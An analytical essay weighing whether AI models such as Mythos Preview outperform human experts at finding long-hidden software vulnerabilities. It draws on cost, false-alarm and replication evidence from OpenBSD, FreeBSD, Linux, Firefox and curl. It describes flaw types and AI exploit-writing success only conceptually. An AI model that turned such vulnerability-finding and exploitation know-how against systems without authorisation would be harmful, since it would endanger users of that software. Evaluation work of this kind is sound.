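Google's use of language models in fuzzing shows how little expertise finding old bugs can require. A fuzzer can test a library only through a fuzz target, a short program that passes the fuzzer's inputs to a chosen part of the library. People usually write these targets by hand, and fuzzers never reach code that no target covers. Google (2024) used a language model to generate more targets for projects in OSS-Fuzz. In one project, the fuzzers had reached 77 lines of code, and with the new targets they reached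 5,434.

The new targets exposed 26 vulnerabilities in projects that had already been fuzzed for hundreds of thousands of hours. One was in OpenSSL and had probably been there for two decades. SC Media reports that the model in all 26 cases was code-bison, an early Google coding model far weaker than the models of 2026.

Google wrote that the existing human-written fuzz targets could not have exposed the OpenSSL flaw, but people could still have written one that did. Writing targets is routine though tedious work for an experienced developer. The model wrote more of them, which allowed an ordinary fuzzer to reach the twenty-year-old flaw and find it. In the library cJSON, an AI-written target exposed a new vulnerability in a function for which a person had already written a target. A second human-written target might have exposed it too.

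### Whether language models are different

Language models work differently from these tools. The font flaw matched a rule already built into cppcheck, and a fuzzer finds crashes without explaining their cause. Mythos Preview, given much the same general instruction each time, found the OpenBSD, FFmpeg and FreeBSD flaws by reading the code and testing suspected bugs, much as a human expert would. If people read the same code for the same purpose and missed the flaws, a new method is a less convincing explanation for the model's success. Greater skill is then more plausible, although greater effort could also explain it.

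A comparison between models gives this view some support. Anthropic runs its models on about a thousand projects from OSS-Fuzz and grades the crashes they produce on a five-step severity scale. Each model ran once at each of roughly 7,000 entry points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 each produced around 250 to 275 crashes in the two mildest grades. Mythos Preview produced 595 in those grades and gained full control of the program in ten other cases. If Mythos Preview's only advantage were that language models were new to this code, the earlier models should have done about as well. The difference suggests that Mythos Preview is considerably more capable than the earlier models, but the test doesn't compare any of them with people.

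However, the more closely the model's method resembles an expert's, the harder it is to argue that the bugs were beyond experts. A kernel programmer can follow Anthropic's explanation of the OpenBSD flaw in a few minutes, so the flaw was not beyond human understanding. This doesn't show that an expert would have found it, because following an explanation is much easier than finding the flaw, just as following a computer proof of an old conjecture is much easier than discovering the proof. It remains unclear how likely an expert would have been to notice the flaw in a given amount of time.

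The published examples also overlap with the targets of older tools. Carlini and colleagues concentrate on memory errors, which fuzzers also look for, partly because AddressSanitizer, a tool that detects when a running program misuses memory, can confirm them reliably. Success would look more like general expertise if the model also found many flaws that never cause a crash, such as one that gives a user access to somebody else's files while the program runs normally. Recognising such a flaw requires understanding what the program is supposed to do.

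Newly written code would be a fairer test than old code, because no earlier method has searched it. If a model found more real flaws there than experts with the same time and tools, its success could not be due to finding flaws that earlier methods had missed.

Researchers could also check how much a model's finds overlap with those of experts. Suppose some code has 100 known flaws, of which experts find 30 and a model finds 40. If the two sets were unrelated, about 12 flaws would appear in both. An overlap of 28 would mean the model finds nearly everything the experts find and more, as a better expert would. An overlap of only five would mean the model is more like a fuzzer, which is a valuable addition to human auditors because its strengths and blind spots differ from theirs.

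Finally, researchers could give the model the same code with the flaw repaired. In the OpenBSD case, they could add only the missing check on the start of the range. A model that had traced how the crash happens should find that it can no longer occur. If it reported the flaw just as often in the repaired version, it would probably be flagging code that merely looks suspicious, as a static analyser often does.

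## How much effort the model spent, and who else finds the same bugs

According to premise 4, the model found the bug through ability rather than greater effort, hints or memory. Setting aside the dispute over contamination, which concerns memory, we still need to examine effort and hints. The model found the OpenBSD flaw over about a thousand runs, and no human auditor gets a thousand fresh attempts at the same program. To judge the model's ability, we need to know everything that went into the search, including the unsuccessful work. The table lists what Carlini and colleagues have made public about the search.

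| What to count | The OpenBSD search |
|---|---|
| Runs | About 1,000 |
| Money | Under $20,000 in total |
| Files covered | A different file for each run, most promising first; no total given |
| Hints | A general request to find a vulnerability, plus the file to focus on |
| Human checking | Triage by Anthropic, then outside reviewers for the most severe finds; no hours given |
| False alarms | No figure for OpenBSD |
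| Searches of other programs that found little | No list |

The cost of searches that find little is easy to overlook. If a team spends $20,000 on each of 20 programs and only one yields a bug that makes the news, that bug cost $400,000 to find. Some of Mythos Preview's searches were disappointing. For example, it found only one minor vulnerability in the file-transfer tool curl. In Linux, it found many flaws that an attacker could trigger over a network, but after several thousand scans it had not managed to turn any of them into a working attack.

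### Twenty thousand dollars of an expert's time

The single run that found the OpenBSD flaw cost under $50, but Carlini and colleagues warn that this number "only makes sense with full hindsight". No one could have known in advance which run would succeed, so the cost of the search must include the runs that failed. The FFmpeg search took several hundred runs and cost about $10,000.

We can estimate how much human work the same money would buy by assuming, for illustration, that a salaried security researcher costs an employer $100 an hour and an outside consultant charges $250.

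| Hourly cost of the expert | OpenBSD search ($20,000) | FFmpeg search ($10,000) | Successful OpenBSD run ($50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 200 hours | 100 hours | 30 minutes |
| $250 | 80 hours | 40 hours | 12 minutes |

The money spent on the model would pay an expert to work on OpenBSD for two to five weeks. Some specialists might well find the flaw in that time, though nobody has tested this. Anyone who quotes only the $50 is comparing the model with an expert who has half an hour at most, which makes the find look much more impressive.

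The $20,000 also paid for several dozen other findings. If there were 40 in all, each cost about $500, which would pay for two to five hours of an expert's time. Finding one flaw in that time would be extraordinarily fast for a person auditing OpenBSD, provided most of the findings were real flaws of some importance. Carlini and colleagues say only that the 27-year-old flaw was the most critical.

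If each run took an hour (the real figure is not public), the model worked for 1,000 hours, about half a working year for a person. But runs can happen at the same time, so with enough computers the whole search could have finished in an afternoon. The model may have needed more working time than an expert and still delivered the result weeks earlier.

Only one run in a thousand found the flaw, but most of those runs were looking at other files, so the useful figure is how many focused on the file with the flaw. One success in two such runs would mean the model is very good at seeing this kind of error, while one in 50 would mean its chance per attempt was only about 2 per cent. The published account is consistent with either.

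Money is probably the fairest single measure of effort, because it covers both computing and people's time, and a software company must choose between hiring auditors and paying for model runs. By that measure, the OpenBSD find alone is good but not clearly beyond what experts could do, though the several dozen other findings might be.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

*How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899* (Heelan, 2025) reports a much smaller experiment with fuller records. Heelan had already found a use-after-free flaw by hand in ksmbd, a part of the Linux kernel that shares files over a network, and tested whether OpenAI's model o3 would find it too. In a use-after-free, a program gives back a piece of memory and then keeps using it.

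The model had considerable help. Heelan gave it about 3,300 lines of code that included everything needed to understand the flaw, explained what ksmbd does, told it to look for use-after-free errors, and urged it not to report doubtful ones. In 100 runs, o3 found the flaw 8 times, reported no bug 66 times, and raised 28 false alarms. These figures add up to 102, perhaps because some runs produced more than one report. Of two older Anthropic models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 found the flaw in three runs and Claude Sonnet 3.5 never found it.

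Even a small detection probability becomes a large one if the searcher can try again. If each run has a chance p of finding a bug, and the runs are independent, the chance that at least one of n runs finds it is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

More runs can make up for less ability, as long as the chance of finding the flaw in each run isn't zero. At o3's 8 per cent chance per run, ten runs have about a 57 per cent chance of finding the flaw, and 50 runs have a 98 per cent chance. Claude Sonnet 3.7, at 3 per cent per run, needs 28 runs to reach 57 per cent. So if a company announced only that its model had found this flaw, readers couldn't tell whether it had run the better model ten times or the worse one 28 times.

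But more runs produce more false alarms. Of the 36 reports o3 made in this test, only 8 were real, and someone had to read all of them to find out. Heelan then gave o3 about 12,000 lines, and it found the known flaw in just one run out of 100. One of the other reports described a flaw that Heelan had not known about. He puts the ratio of real findings to noise at about 1 to 50. If each report takes an hour to check, an expert would spend about 50 hours for each real vulnerability, and the price of the runs doesn't include that time.

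The new flaw arises when two connections share one session with the server. When a user logs off on one of them, the kernel discards the record of that user, although the other connection may still be using it. Heelan had been auditing this code and already knew about shared sessions from an earlier find, but he missed this consequence, which o3 found. His proposed repair for the first flaw had the same weakness, which some of o3's reports had pointed out. This is better evidence than the age of a bug, because we know that a capable person had studied the same code for the same purpose. Ranking the two from this one example would still be misleading, because Heelan had also found a flaw that o3 missed in 92 per cent of its runs.

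Mythos Preview's searches depended less on human checking because AddressSanitizer could confirm most of the errors being sought. Carlini and colleagues had encountered no false positives in FFmpeg. They concede that this near-perfect check doesn't work for logic bugs, where the program runs normally but does something its designers didn't intend.

The independent reviewers had examined 1,752 of Mythos Preview's serious findings by May 2026. If each review took four hours, that is about 7,000 hours of human work, or three and a half years for one full-time expert. A comparison that counts only the model's computing leaves out this work, but it would be equally unfair to count against the model any checks that a human auditor's findings would also need.

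### One file after another in the Linux kernel

Carlini used an even simpler search to find the 23-year-old Linux flaw before the Mythos announcement. *Claude Code Found a Linux Vulnerability Hidden for 23 Years* reproduces a script similar to his. The script went through the whole kernel one file at a time. For each file, it presented the task to Claude Opus 4.6 as a security competition and prompted it to find a vulnerability, with a hint to look at that file.

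The script gave this same hint for every file, so the hint contained no information about where the flaw was. Heelan, by contrast, chose code that he knew to be faulty and named the type of error in his instructions. But the script did suggest every time that there was something to find, which could encourage a model to report flaws in sound code and leave more reports to check.

The flaw was in NFS, another system for sharing files over a network. The server keeps a copy of its latest reply in case a client asks for it again. In 2003 a programmer reserved 112 bytes for this copy, which was enough for the largest reply that the server then had to keep. The programmer noted that file locking would come "soon". When the server refuses to lock a file because someone else has locked it, its reply includes an identifier for the lock's owner, which can be 1,024 bytes long. The whole reply can be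 1,056 bytes, more than nine times the 112 bytes reserved.

The number 112 was correct for the operations the programmer had in mind, and a long owner identifier is unusual but legal. To see the problem, a reader has to connect a size chosen for one set of operations with a reply that belongs to another. An expert could do this, but would have to be thinking about both parts of the code at once. A search that starts afresh in every file has many chances to make that connection.

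Carlini said at the time that he had several hundred more crashes he hadn't reported because he hadn't had time to check them. Only five vulnerabilities that he had fixed or reported were public then. So we don't know how many of the crashes were real flaws, or how many hours he worked for each flaw he confirmed.

But effort alone does not explain Carlini's results. He tried to reproduce them with Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which were about eight and six months old. The older models found only a small fraction of what Opus 4.6 had found, although a script can run them just as many times.

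### Comparing models at equal effort

In the comparison on OSS-Fuzz projects, every model had exactly one run at each of about 7,000 entry points, so a larger number of runs can't explain the difference in results. Mythos Preview took full control of ten programs, while neither Claude Sonnet 4.6 nor Opus 4.6 got beyond the third of the five severity grades.

But the same number of runs may cost more with one model than with the other. Suppose a run of Mythos Preview costs five times as much as a run of Opus 4.6 and is five times as likely to take full control of a program. The two models would then be equally good value. Opus 4.6 would succeed about twice in 7,000 runs on average, with about a 14 per cent chance of not succeeding at all. The result therefore shows that Mythos Preview is better per attempt, but leaves some doubt about whether it is better per dollar.

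Another test leaves less doubt, because the gap between the two models was too large for any plausible difference in price to cancel out. Carlini and colleagues asked both models to write exploits for flaws in the part of the Firefox browser that runs JavaScript. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. When the researchers repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it succeeded 181 times.

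That test measured the ability to exploit flaws a model had already found. Other evidence also suggests that Mythos Preview improved most at exploitation. The internet company Cloudflare, which tried several models, reports that earlier ones would find an interesting bug and explain why it mattered, but stop there. Mythos Preview could combine several minor bugs into one serious attack. Semgrep likewise considers exploit generation the model's biggest advance. But the argument from old bugs is about finding bugs, not exploiting them.

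The model's lead in finding flaws seems to depend on the type of flaw. Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* tested 17 combinations of model and settings on flaws that let one user reach another user's data because the program doesn't check who is asking. Mythos placed 15th for recall, the share of the known flaws it found. A freely downloadable model did better at $4.29 a run, and an earlier Claude model found 69 per cent more flaws with the same proportion of correct reports. The comparison isn't entirely fair, since Mythos was looking for many kinds of vulnerability at once and Semgrep scored its answers by a different method. Still, a large lead on memory errors may not carry over to other kinds of flaw.

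None of these tests includes people. A model that is far better than its predecessor may still be worse than an expert, or the predecessor may already have been better than one.

### What small models can do with the right code

If much weaker models can find the same old bugs, the finds can't be evidence of exceptional ability. Fort argues in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that weaker models can find them. He founded AISLE, which runs a competing AI system for finding vulnerabilities. All eight small or cheap models passed AISLE's FreeBSD test, but he gave each one only the faulty function and an explanation of which data came from the network.

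The OpenBSD flaw was much harder. Only one of the eight models, GPT-OSS-120b, identified the whole sequence of events that leads to the crash, and another, Kimi K2, identified part of it. Qwen3 32B, which had correctly rated the FreeBSD flaw as critical, labeled the OpenBSD code robust. Fort acknowledges that the prompts often contained hints, such as a suggestion to consider how numbers wrap around, which is central to the OpenBSD flaw. He describes the results as an upper bound on what the models would achieve in a fully autonomous scan.

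Critics reply that choosing the code was the hard part. A model that receives one suspicious function doesn't have to decide which of many thousands of functions deserves attention. Similarly, a chess player solving puzzles knows that every position contains a winning move, and will find combinations they would miss in a real game.

A reader, Chase Brower, then gave one of the models the repaired FreeBSD function, and it still reported a vulnerability. Fort repeated the test with six models, running each three times on each version. They flagged the faulty version in all 18 runs, but they also flagged the repaired version in 12 of 18. Three of the models flagged both versions every time. Their likelihood ratio is 1, so their warnings are no evidence that the code contains a flaw. GPT-OSS-120b was right in all six of its runs.

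### From one function to a whole kernel

In reply to the first objection, Fort built a scanner that goes through every file. *System Over Model* describes its three steps. First, a cheap model writes a short briefing on what the file does and where untrusted data enters. A second request uses the briefing to look for flaws, with examples of common memory errors in the prompt. Over several further rounds, a model then challenges each finding and can search the rest of the program for evidence.

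Fort tested the scanner on the complete 1,653-line file that had contained the FreeBSD flaw, again running each of six models three times. It found the flaw in 13 of 18 runs. On the repaired file, it wrongly reported the flaw in only 1 of 18 runs. The extra rounds of checking had evidently removed most of the false alarms about this flaw, though the count excludes any other false alarms in the file.

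The scanner treats each file separately, so its chance of flagging this one shouldn't depend on whether a person picked the file or the scanner reached it during a sweep. That answers much of the criticism for FreeBSD. But in a sweep, somebody also has to recognise the correct warning among the false ones. FreeBSD's kernel has about 35,000 files, so if the scanner wrongly flagged even 1 per cent of them, it would produce 350 false reports.

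When Fort scanned the whole kernel, hundreds of findings survived the automatic checks, and his team looked closely at the 30 to 40 with the highest confidence scores. Several were real bugs, including a memory error about 26 years old whose severity FreeBSD's security team was still assessing. Fort does not show that the famous 17-year-old flaw would have ranked high enough for his team to look at it.

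All the computing for this work, including a scan of OpenBSD's kernel, cost less than $100. If each of the 35 or so findings took two hours to review at $100 an hour, the review cost about $7,000, which would be nearly all of the total expense.

The 26-year-old bug also shows why a bug's age is a poor measure of the ability of the model that found it. GPT-5.4-nano, which found this one, was the smallest and cheapest model in OpenAI's range, and Fort says it could not reliably produce its answers in the format he asked for. The popular argument would imply that this model is also superior to human experts.

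### Why the replications disagree

Other companies tested whole files with larger models. In *Needles and haystacks*, Semgrep gave five models, including Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, the file and simply asked them to find the vulnerability in it. None identified the FreeBSD or the OpenBSD flaw in eight tests per model. Vidoc Security's *We reproduced Anthropic's Mythos findings with public models*, however, reports that both Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 found the FreeBSD flaw, Opus 4.6 also found the OpenBSD one, and both had partial success on FFmpeg. These tests cost less than $30 a file.

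| Test | What the model received | FreeBSD flaw | OpenBSD flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and colleagues | Whole program, one file in focus per run | Found | Found in about 1,000 runs |
| Fort, first test | Relevant code, with hints | 8 of 8 models | 1 of 8 fully, 1 partly |
| Fort, second test | Whole file, with several rounds of checking | 13 of 18 runs | No result reported |
| Semgrep | Whole file, plain request | 0 of 5 models | 0 of 5 models |
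| Vidoc Security | Individual files | 2 of 2 models | 1 of 2 models |

GPT-5.4 found the FreeBSD flaw in all three runs with Fort's scanner but in none of Semgrep's tests. The model was the same, so the scaffold and prompts must have made a large difference. Chance also affects the results. In *System Over Model, Tested*, clearbluejar ran Fort's scanner on about 50 FreeBSD files with two freely downloadable models. Both seemed at first to have missed the flaw, but a second run cast doubt on that.

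AISLE has shown that recognising the FreeBSD flaw doesn't require an exceptional model, and that a cheap sweep can find real, old bugs in a famous kernel. Its later post, *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, adds that AISLE and Anthropic were each credited with three CVEs in one FreeBSD release cycle. The critics have shown that the OpenBSD flaw is a much harder test and that a detection means little without a count of false alarms. Semgrep recalls that after Heartbleed became public, many companies rushed to announce that their tools could find it too.

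Everyone who tested models on the OpenBSD flaw after April 2026 already knew that it existed and which code contained it. Vidoc Security's result suggests that Opus 4.6 could have found the flaw, at least with a suitable scaffold, but none of these tests started with all of OpenBSD's code. Mythos Preview's discovery of the OpenBSD flaw therefore remains the best evidence of ability among Anthropic's well-known examples. The FreeBSD discovery is among the weakest.

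### When two systems find the same bug

The 18-year-old EDK II flaw is a stronger replication because neither team knew the other had found it. According to The Hacker News, Google's firmware security team discovered it in May 2026. Its system, built on Google's Gemini models, compares possible findings, removes duplicates and checks whether an attacker could reach the faulty code before an engineer sees the results. Anthropic's model found the flaw in early September, working from the code alone, without crash reports or testing tools. The public learned of it only in October.

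After 18 years without a public report, two teams found the flaw within four months. At the rediscovery rate in the RAND study, 5.7 per cent a year, the chance that a second team finds a particular flaw within four months is about 2 per cent. But a company that finds 1,600 serious flaws should expect about 30 such coincidences even at the old rate, and journalists are more likely to write about those than about flaws that only one team found. This case is therefore only weak evidence that rediscovery has become more common, though several teams also reported the same PHP flaws in 2026.

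We learn more about the flaw itself from a rediscovery. Suppose that either only the best model can find the flaw, and a different company's system has a 5 per cent chance of finding it, or most good AI systems can find it, and the chance is 60 per cent. A second discovery then has a likelihood ratio of 60/5, or 12, in favour of the second possibility. If we initially thought the two equally likely, our confidence that most good systems can find the flaw should rise from 50 to about 92 per cent.

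In that case, the find is poor evidence that either Anthropic's or Google's model is exceptional among AI systems. It may still be evidence that AI systems in general can find flaws that people have missed. Similarly, when fuzzing was new, several teams with similar tools found old bugs in the same programs, and nobody took this as evidence that a particular fuzzer surpassed the programming skill of the people who wrote those programs.

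The two teams may also have had the same reasons to search this networking code. Quarkslab's findings and the maintainers' own list of urgent unmaintained packages had both drawn attention to it, and a human firmware specialist starting a search in 2026 would have had good reason to begin there too. The two discoveries may have come close together partly because the code had finally attracted attention.

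AI companies could help to separate these explanations by publishing how often another team independently reports a flaw before it is fixed, and whether that team used AI. If other teams using AI often found the same flaws but human auditors searching the same code rarely did, that would suggest that the AI method mattered more than the extra attention. If human auditors found them about as often, the main change in 2026 would be that people had started looking for these flaws.

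## What exceeding human experts means, and how models compare directly

Premise 5 is that what is true of one bug is true of the whole skill, and the conclusion is that the model exceeds human experts. "Exceeds" can mean at least seven things here, and a model can exceed people in some senses but not others. A spellchecker is faster, cheaper and more thorough than any proofreader, but it may accept "there" where the writer meant "their".

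| The model is… | What we would have to measure | What an old bug adds |
|---|---|---|
| faster | The hours each side needs to find the same flaws | Nothing, since a bug's age is not time spent searching |
| cheaper | The full cost of each search | Nothing, unless we also know what the failed runs cost |
| broader in coverage | How much code each side examines | Some support, especially if nobody had examined that code |
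| better than a typical expert | What each finds in the same code in the same time | Some support, if several experts had searched that code |
| better than the best expert given equal time | The same, with the best experts | Very little, because the best experts may never have looked |
| better than all experts together | Everything each side finds and misses | Only that people had not found everything |
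| able to find what no expert could | Whether good experts fail even with ample time | Very little, because failing to find a bug doesn't prove inability |

A model that finds a 27-year-old flaw has shown that it can find at least one flaw that human experts missed. But to beat all experts together, it would have to be able to find more flaws than people have found, or every flaw that they have found. OpenBSD's auditors, for example, have fixed thousands of problems, and we don't know how many of those Mythos Preview would have found.

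### Firefox before and after

The web browser Firefox provides much better evidence than any single bug, because Mozilla counted security fixes before and after it started using AI. A scan with Claude Opus 4.6 led to 22 security fixes in Firefox 148. Two versions later, according to Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered*, Firefox 150 included fixes for 271 vulnerabilities that an early version of Mythos Preview had found.

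*Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* reports that Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 bugs as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. A high rating means ordinary browsing could trigger the bug, but it doesn't mean anyone has built a working attack. Mozilla usually judges from the type of crash and assumes a determined attacker might be able to exploit the bug.

Throughout 2025, Mozilla fixed about 20 to 30 security bugs a month. The number rose to between 60 and 70 in February and March 2026, and to 423 in April.

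| How the bugs fixed in April 2026 came to light | Number |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, fixed in Firefox 150 | 271 |
| Mythos Preview, fixed in other releases | about 37 |
| Other AI models | about 37 |
| Fuzzing and other methods | about 37 |
| Reports from outside Mozilla | 41 |
| Total | 423 |

The 271 bugs alone equal nearly eleven months of fixes at the 2025 rate. This is strong evidence that the model can cover a lot of code quickly. But the other rows show that Mozilla and outsiders were also paying more attention to Firefox's security. Even without the bugs Mozilla found using AI models, the April total would have been about 78, three times the usual number. Some of the outside reporters probably used AI too, and more than 100 people at Mozilla and elsewhere contributed code to the effort.

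The comparison between 22 and 271 doesn't isolate the difference between the two models either, because the scaffold also changed. Mozilla's early experiments with GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 had produced too many false alarms to be practical. After fixing the bugs that Anthropic reported in February, Mozilla built a scaffold on top of its fuzzing system that let the model write and run a test for each suspected bug and discard those it couldn't reproduce. Engineers watched the first searches and adjusted the instructions, then ran many searches in parallel, each on a different file. They also added steps to remove duplicates and track each bug until it was fixed.

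Mozilla first ran all of this with Opus 4.6, which it says had already found an impressive number of unknown vulnerabilities. When Mythos Preview became available, the engineers only had to swap it in. Mozilla writes that better models improve every stage, but it doesn't give results for both models with the same scaffold on the same code. Some of the improvement must be due to the scaffold, but we can't say how much.

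A searcher no better than earlier ones would be unlikely to find 271 flaws in well-searched code. By the limit worked out earlier for repeated audits, such a searcher could expect to find that many after ten equally thorough searches only if Firefox had started with at least 7,400 flaws, or about 74,000 after a hundred searches. But people may never have searched so much of Firefox with this much effort, in which case the limit doesn't apply. The count therefore shows that Mythos Preview and its scaffold searched either much better or much more than anyone before them.

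### Mozilla's two judgements

Mozilla's engineers, who have spent years studying reports from leading security researchers, write in a post that Mythos Preview is "every bit as capable" as those researchers. They report finding no category or complexity of vulnerability that humans can find and the model can't, and also no bugs that "couldn't have been found by an elite human researcher".

Together, these judgements mean that the model and the best human researchers can find the same kinds of flaw, but the model can find many more of them in a given month. This supports the claim that the model is faster and covers more code, and contradicts the claim that it finds flaws no expert could. It doesn't show which would find more flaws in equal time, because Mozilla did not have an elite researcher examine the same files.

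The bugs Mozilla has published fit this description, since each takes patience to find but comes from a familiar kind of mistake. One appeared only if a table cell stretched over more than 65,535 rows, because Firefox stored the number of rows in 16 bits. Fuzzers had missed it for years, and the same limit caused the FFmpeg flaw. Another bug, 20 years old, was in code that transforms documents, where under unusual conditions one step could discard a table in memory while another was still using an entry from it. A 15-year-old bug required several rare conditions in distant parts of the browser to occur together.

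The model's failed attacks also resembled human work. Outside researchers had repeatedly escaped from Firefox's sandbox, the barrier that confines a web page's code, by tampering with certain shared objects. Mozilla eventually made those objects unchangeable. It saw in its logs that the models had tried the same approach many times and that this change had stopped them.

Both judgements deserve some caution. Mozilla worked with Anthropic on the project, though it had little reason to welcome a poor tool because it had to deal with any false alarms. The statement about elite researchers relies on hindsight, since a bug is much easier to understand once explained than to find among millions of lines of code.

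### One flaw in curl, and then dozens

Phones, cars and servers all use curl to transfer data over the internet. Daniel Stenberg, its lead developer, describes a much less impressive result in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*. He had accepted an offer of access to Mythos Preview but never got access, so someone else ran the model on curl and sent him the report on 6 May 2026.

The report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities in about 178,000 lines of code. After several hours of checking, curl's security team agreed that one was a vulnerability and rated it low severity. Of the other four, three described behaviour explained in curl's documentation and one was an ordinary bug. The report also described about twenty bugs that it did not class as vulnerabilities, and Stenberg found few false alarms among them.

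Stenberg concluded that the excitement about the model was "primarily marketing". He saw no evidence that this setup found more, or more advanced, problems than earlier AI tools had. But in the same post he wrote that AI tools are significantly better at finding security flaws than any traditional code analyser, and that every modern model is now good at it. Like Mozilla, he had not seen AI report a completely new kind of vulnerability.

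One explanation for the difference from Firefox is that other AI tools had already searched curl. Over the previous eight to ten months, AISLE, Zeropath and OpenAI's Codex Security had led to 200 to 300 bug fixes, including probably a dozen or more vulnerabilities. Stenberg points out that the first tools had easier bugs to find. If this were the whole explanation, though, curl should have had few vulnerabilities left.

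Curl had many vulnerabilities. Its June release fixed 18, as Arghire reports in *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl*. The next release fixed nine, and Stenberg (2026), in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, announced 22 more for October. That makes 49 in five months, presumably including the one the May scan found. If all 49 were already in the code in May, the scan found about 2 per cent of them. The real share is probably somewhat higher, since some may have been added after May.

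At least one of them was certainly there, because AISLE's system found a flaw that dated from March 2001, older than the FFmpeg and FreeBSD flaws that made Mythos Preview famous. To save time, curl can reuse an existing connection for a new request. It sometimes did so even after a program had changed the certificate or key that identifies the program to the server, so the new request could go out under the old identity. AISLE also found three memory errors that curl fixed in June, although the count in the May report was "zero memory-safety vulnerabilities".

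A single scan evidently finds only some of the flaws in a program. The May scan also had a weaker way of checking suspected flaws than Mozilla did. According to the scan's notes, it confirmed each one by rereading the source code, whereas Mozilla's scaffold ran a test.

Anthropic's later results on curl were mixed. In September, Luna Tong of Anthropic used the company's new OSS Scanner to find one of the worst vulnerabilities in curl in a long time. The project had published only two other high-severity vulnerabilities since 2021. If a server broke off an upload at a particular moment, curl could discard its record of the transfer but keep a pointer to it, then use that pointer while shutting down. In *A UAF turned RCE*, Stenberg calls the report "awesome", though he thinks a successful attack would be extremely difficult.

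In November, the same service sent curl a list of 45 supposed vulnerabilities. Stenberg writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the team confirmed five as vulnerabilities, all of low severity. Another 36 were real bugs without a security risk, three were not bugs, and one recommended a change that would have created the vulnerability it warned about. So 41 of the 45 reports identified a real problem, but only five (11 per cent) identified a vulnerability, partly because curl had recently raised its threshold for what counts as one.

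These results are hard to reconcile with reviewers' earlier judgement that 90.6 per cent of Mythos Preview's serious findings were real, unless we account for severity. That figure covered only findings that the model had rated high or critical, while almost all of the November findings were rated low. A model may be good at recognising serious memory errors but poor at deciding whether a minor oddity endangers anyone. Human expertise includes both skills, and a model's success at the first does not show that it has the second.

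### What people find after a model has searched

If an old bug counts against the people who searched before the model, a bug that a person finds after the model has searched should count against the model. People found several such bugs in Firefox in the weeks after the Mythos Preview fixes.

A researcher known as ggwhyp hoped to demonstrate an attack on Firefox at Pwn2Own, a contest where researchers attack fully updated software live. The organisers had no room for the entry, so ggwhyp reported the flaws to Mozilla instead. Security Point Break's *Pwn2Own Finds an AI Problem of Its Own* (2026) describes the attack as a full chain, meaning opening a web page was enough to let the attacker run programs on a Windows computer. Mozilla's security advisory of 12 May 2026 credits ggwhyp with reporting four high-impact flaws, three in the JavaScript engine and one that allowed an escape from the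 sandbox.

Other people had evidently found at least part of the same chain. Dustin Childs of the Zero Day Initiative, which runs the contest, told Security Point Break that Mozilla's fix had eliminated other Firefox entries. So several researchers may have known about a flaw that Mozilla had not fixed despite its large AI search.

Mozilla's advisory for Firefox 151, published a week later, credits outside reporters with finding several more high-impact flaws, including another sandbox escape. The July advisory for Firefox 153 lists still more.

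The flaws ggwhyp found in Firefox don't show that ggwhyp is better than Mythos Preview at finding vulnerabilities. Mozilla writes that its searches concentrated on particular files and functions, so the model may never have examined the faulty code. It may also have already found some of the flaws, which were still waiting to be fixed. And many people search Firefox, so the most successful of them will find something the model missed even if most find nothing. The same objections apply to the argument that a model exceeds human experts because it found old bugs they had missed.

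The later finds show that the model had not found everything an expert could find in Firefox. Mozilla never claimed otherwise, and wrote that it had not yet found all of the browser's hidden bugs. But it predicted that defenders can "finally find them all". If that is right, outside reports of serious flaws in old Firefox code should become rare over the next few years.

Few of the people in these comparisons still work without AI. At Pwn2Own Berlin in May 2026, contestants demonstrated 47 previously unknown vulnerabilities and won $1,298,250 (Childs, 2026, *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026*). Trend Micro, the security company which runs the contest, reports that most contestants used AI agents to develop their attacks and that only a few teams worked entirely without AI. A second Trend Micro review, *GenAI Is Both Hunter and Hunted at Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (2026), makes the stronger claim that every team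 used language models in some part of its work.

Childs told Security Point Break that the contest also shows that "advanced researchers are still finding bugs missed by AI code reviews". That is probably true, but many of those researchers had an AI model helping them, so the contest is better evidence that skilled people add something to AI than that they can match it alone. The same is true of curl's vulnerability reports. By November its maintainers had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026, and Stenberg writes that all of the hundreds of reports from recent months had involved AI to some extent.

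### Measuring what each side misses

Neither kind of find tells us a searcher's recall. To calculate that, we need to know how many bugs there are.

When nobody knows the total, researchers can estimate recall from overlap. Imagine that experts and a model search the same version of a program without seeing each other's results. The experts find 20 flaws, the model finds 60, and 15 are on both lists. The model has found 15 of the experts' 20, which suggests a recall of about 75 per cent. The experts have found 15 of the model's 60, which suggests 25 per cent. If the two searches are independent, the total number of flaws is about

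20 × 60 / 15 = 80.

Some flaws are hard for everyone to find, so the true total is usually higher than this method estimates, and both recall figures are too high. The method doesn't work on the Firefox results because Mozilla fixed the flaws the model found before most of the later researchers reported theirs, so the flaws that both would have found were already gone.

The alternative is to plant bugs in a program and count how many the searcher finds. The American defence research agency DARPA did this in the 2025 final of its AI Cyber Challenge, where AI systems had access to conventional security tools. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the systems found 77 per cent of the planted vulnerabilities, as well as flaws that the organisers had not planted. That is a high share, but planted bugs may be easier to find than those that have survived for twenty years, and we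 can't tell from this figure how many an expert would have found.

In a newer test, *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026) compared eight AI agents on code changes that had each introduced a vulnerability. The best four, including Claude Opus 5.5 and a version of GPT-6, each found about three in four of the vulnerabilities. On harder cases, which only a few of the other agents could find, the best four found about half. The other four found at most one in five.

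With the same scaffold and settings, GPT-6 Sol found 58 vulnerabilities that its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, had missed, and missed only four that GPT-5.6 Sol had found. The Firefox evidence doesn't include a comparison like this, where only the model changed.

The agents tended to miss the same vulnerabilities. The best three together missed about 10 per cent, whereas three agents that each found 75 per cent independently would together miss only about 1.6 per cent (0.25³). All eight missed 23 vulnerabilities, and the four weaker agents found only one that the four best had missed. Human auditors probably have common blind spots too. Someone who finds far fewer flaws than an agent could still be valuable if they can spot some of those 23.

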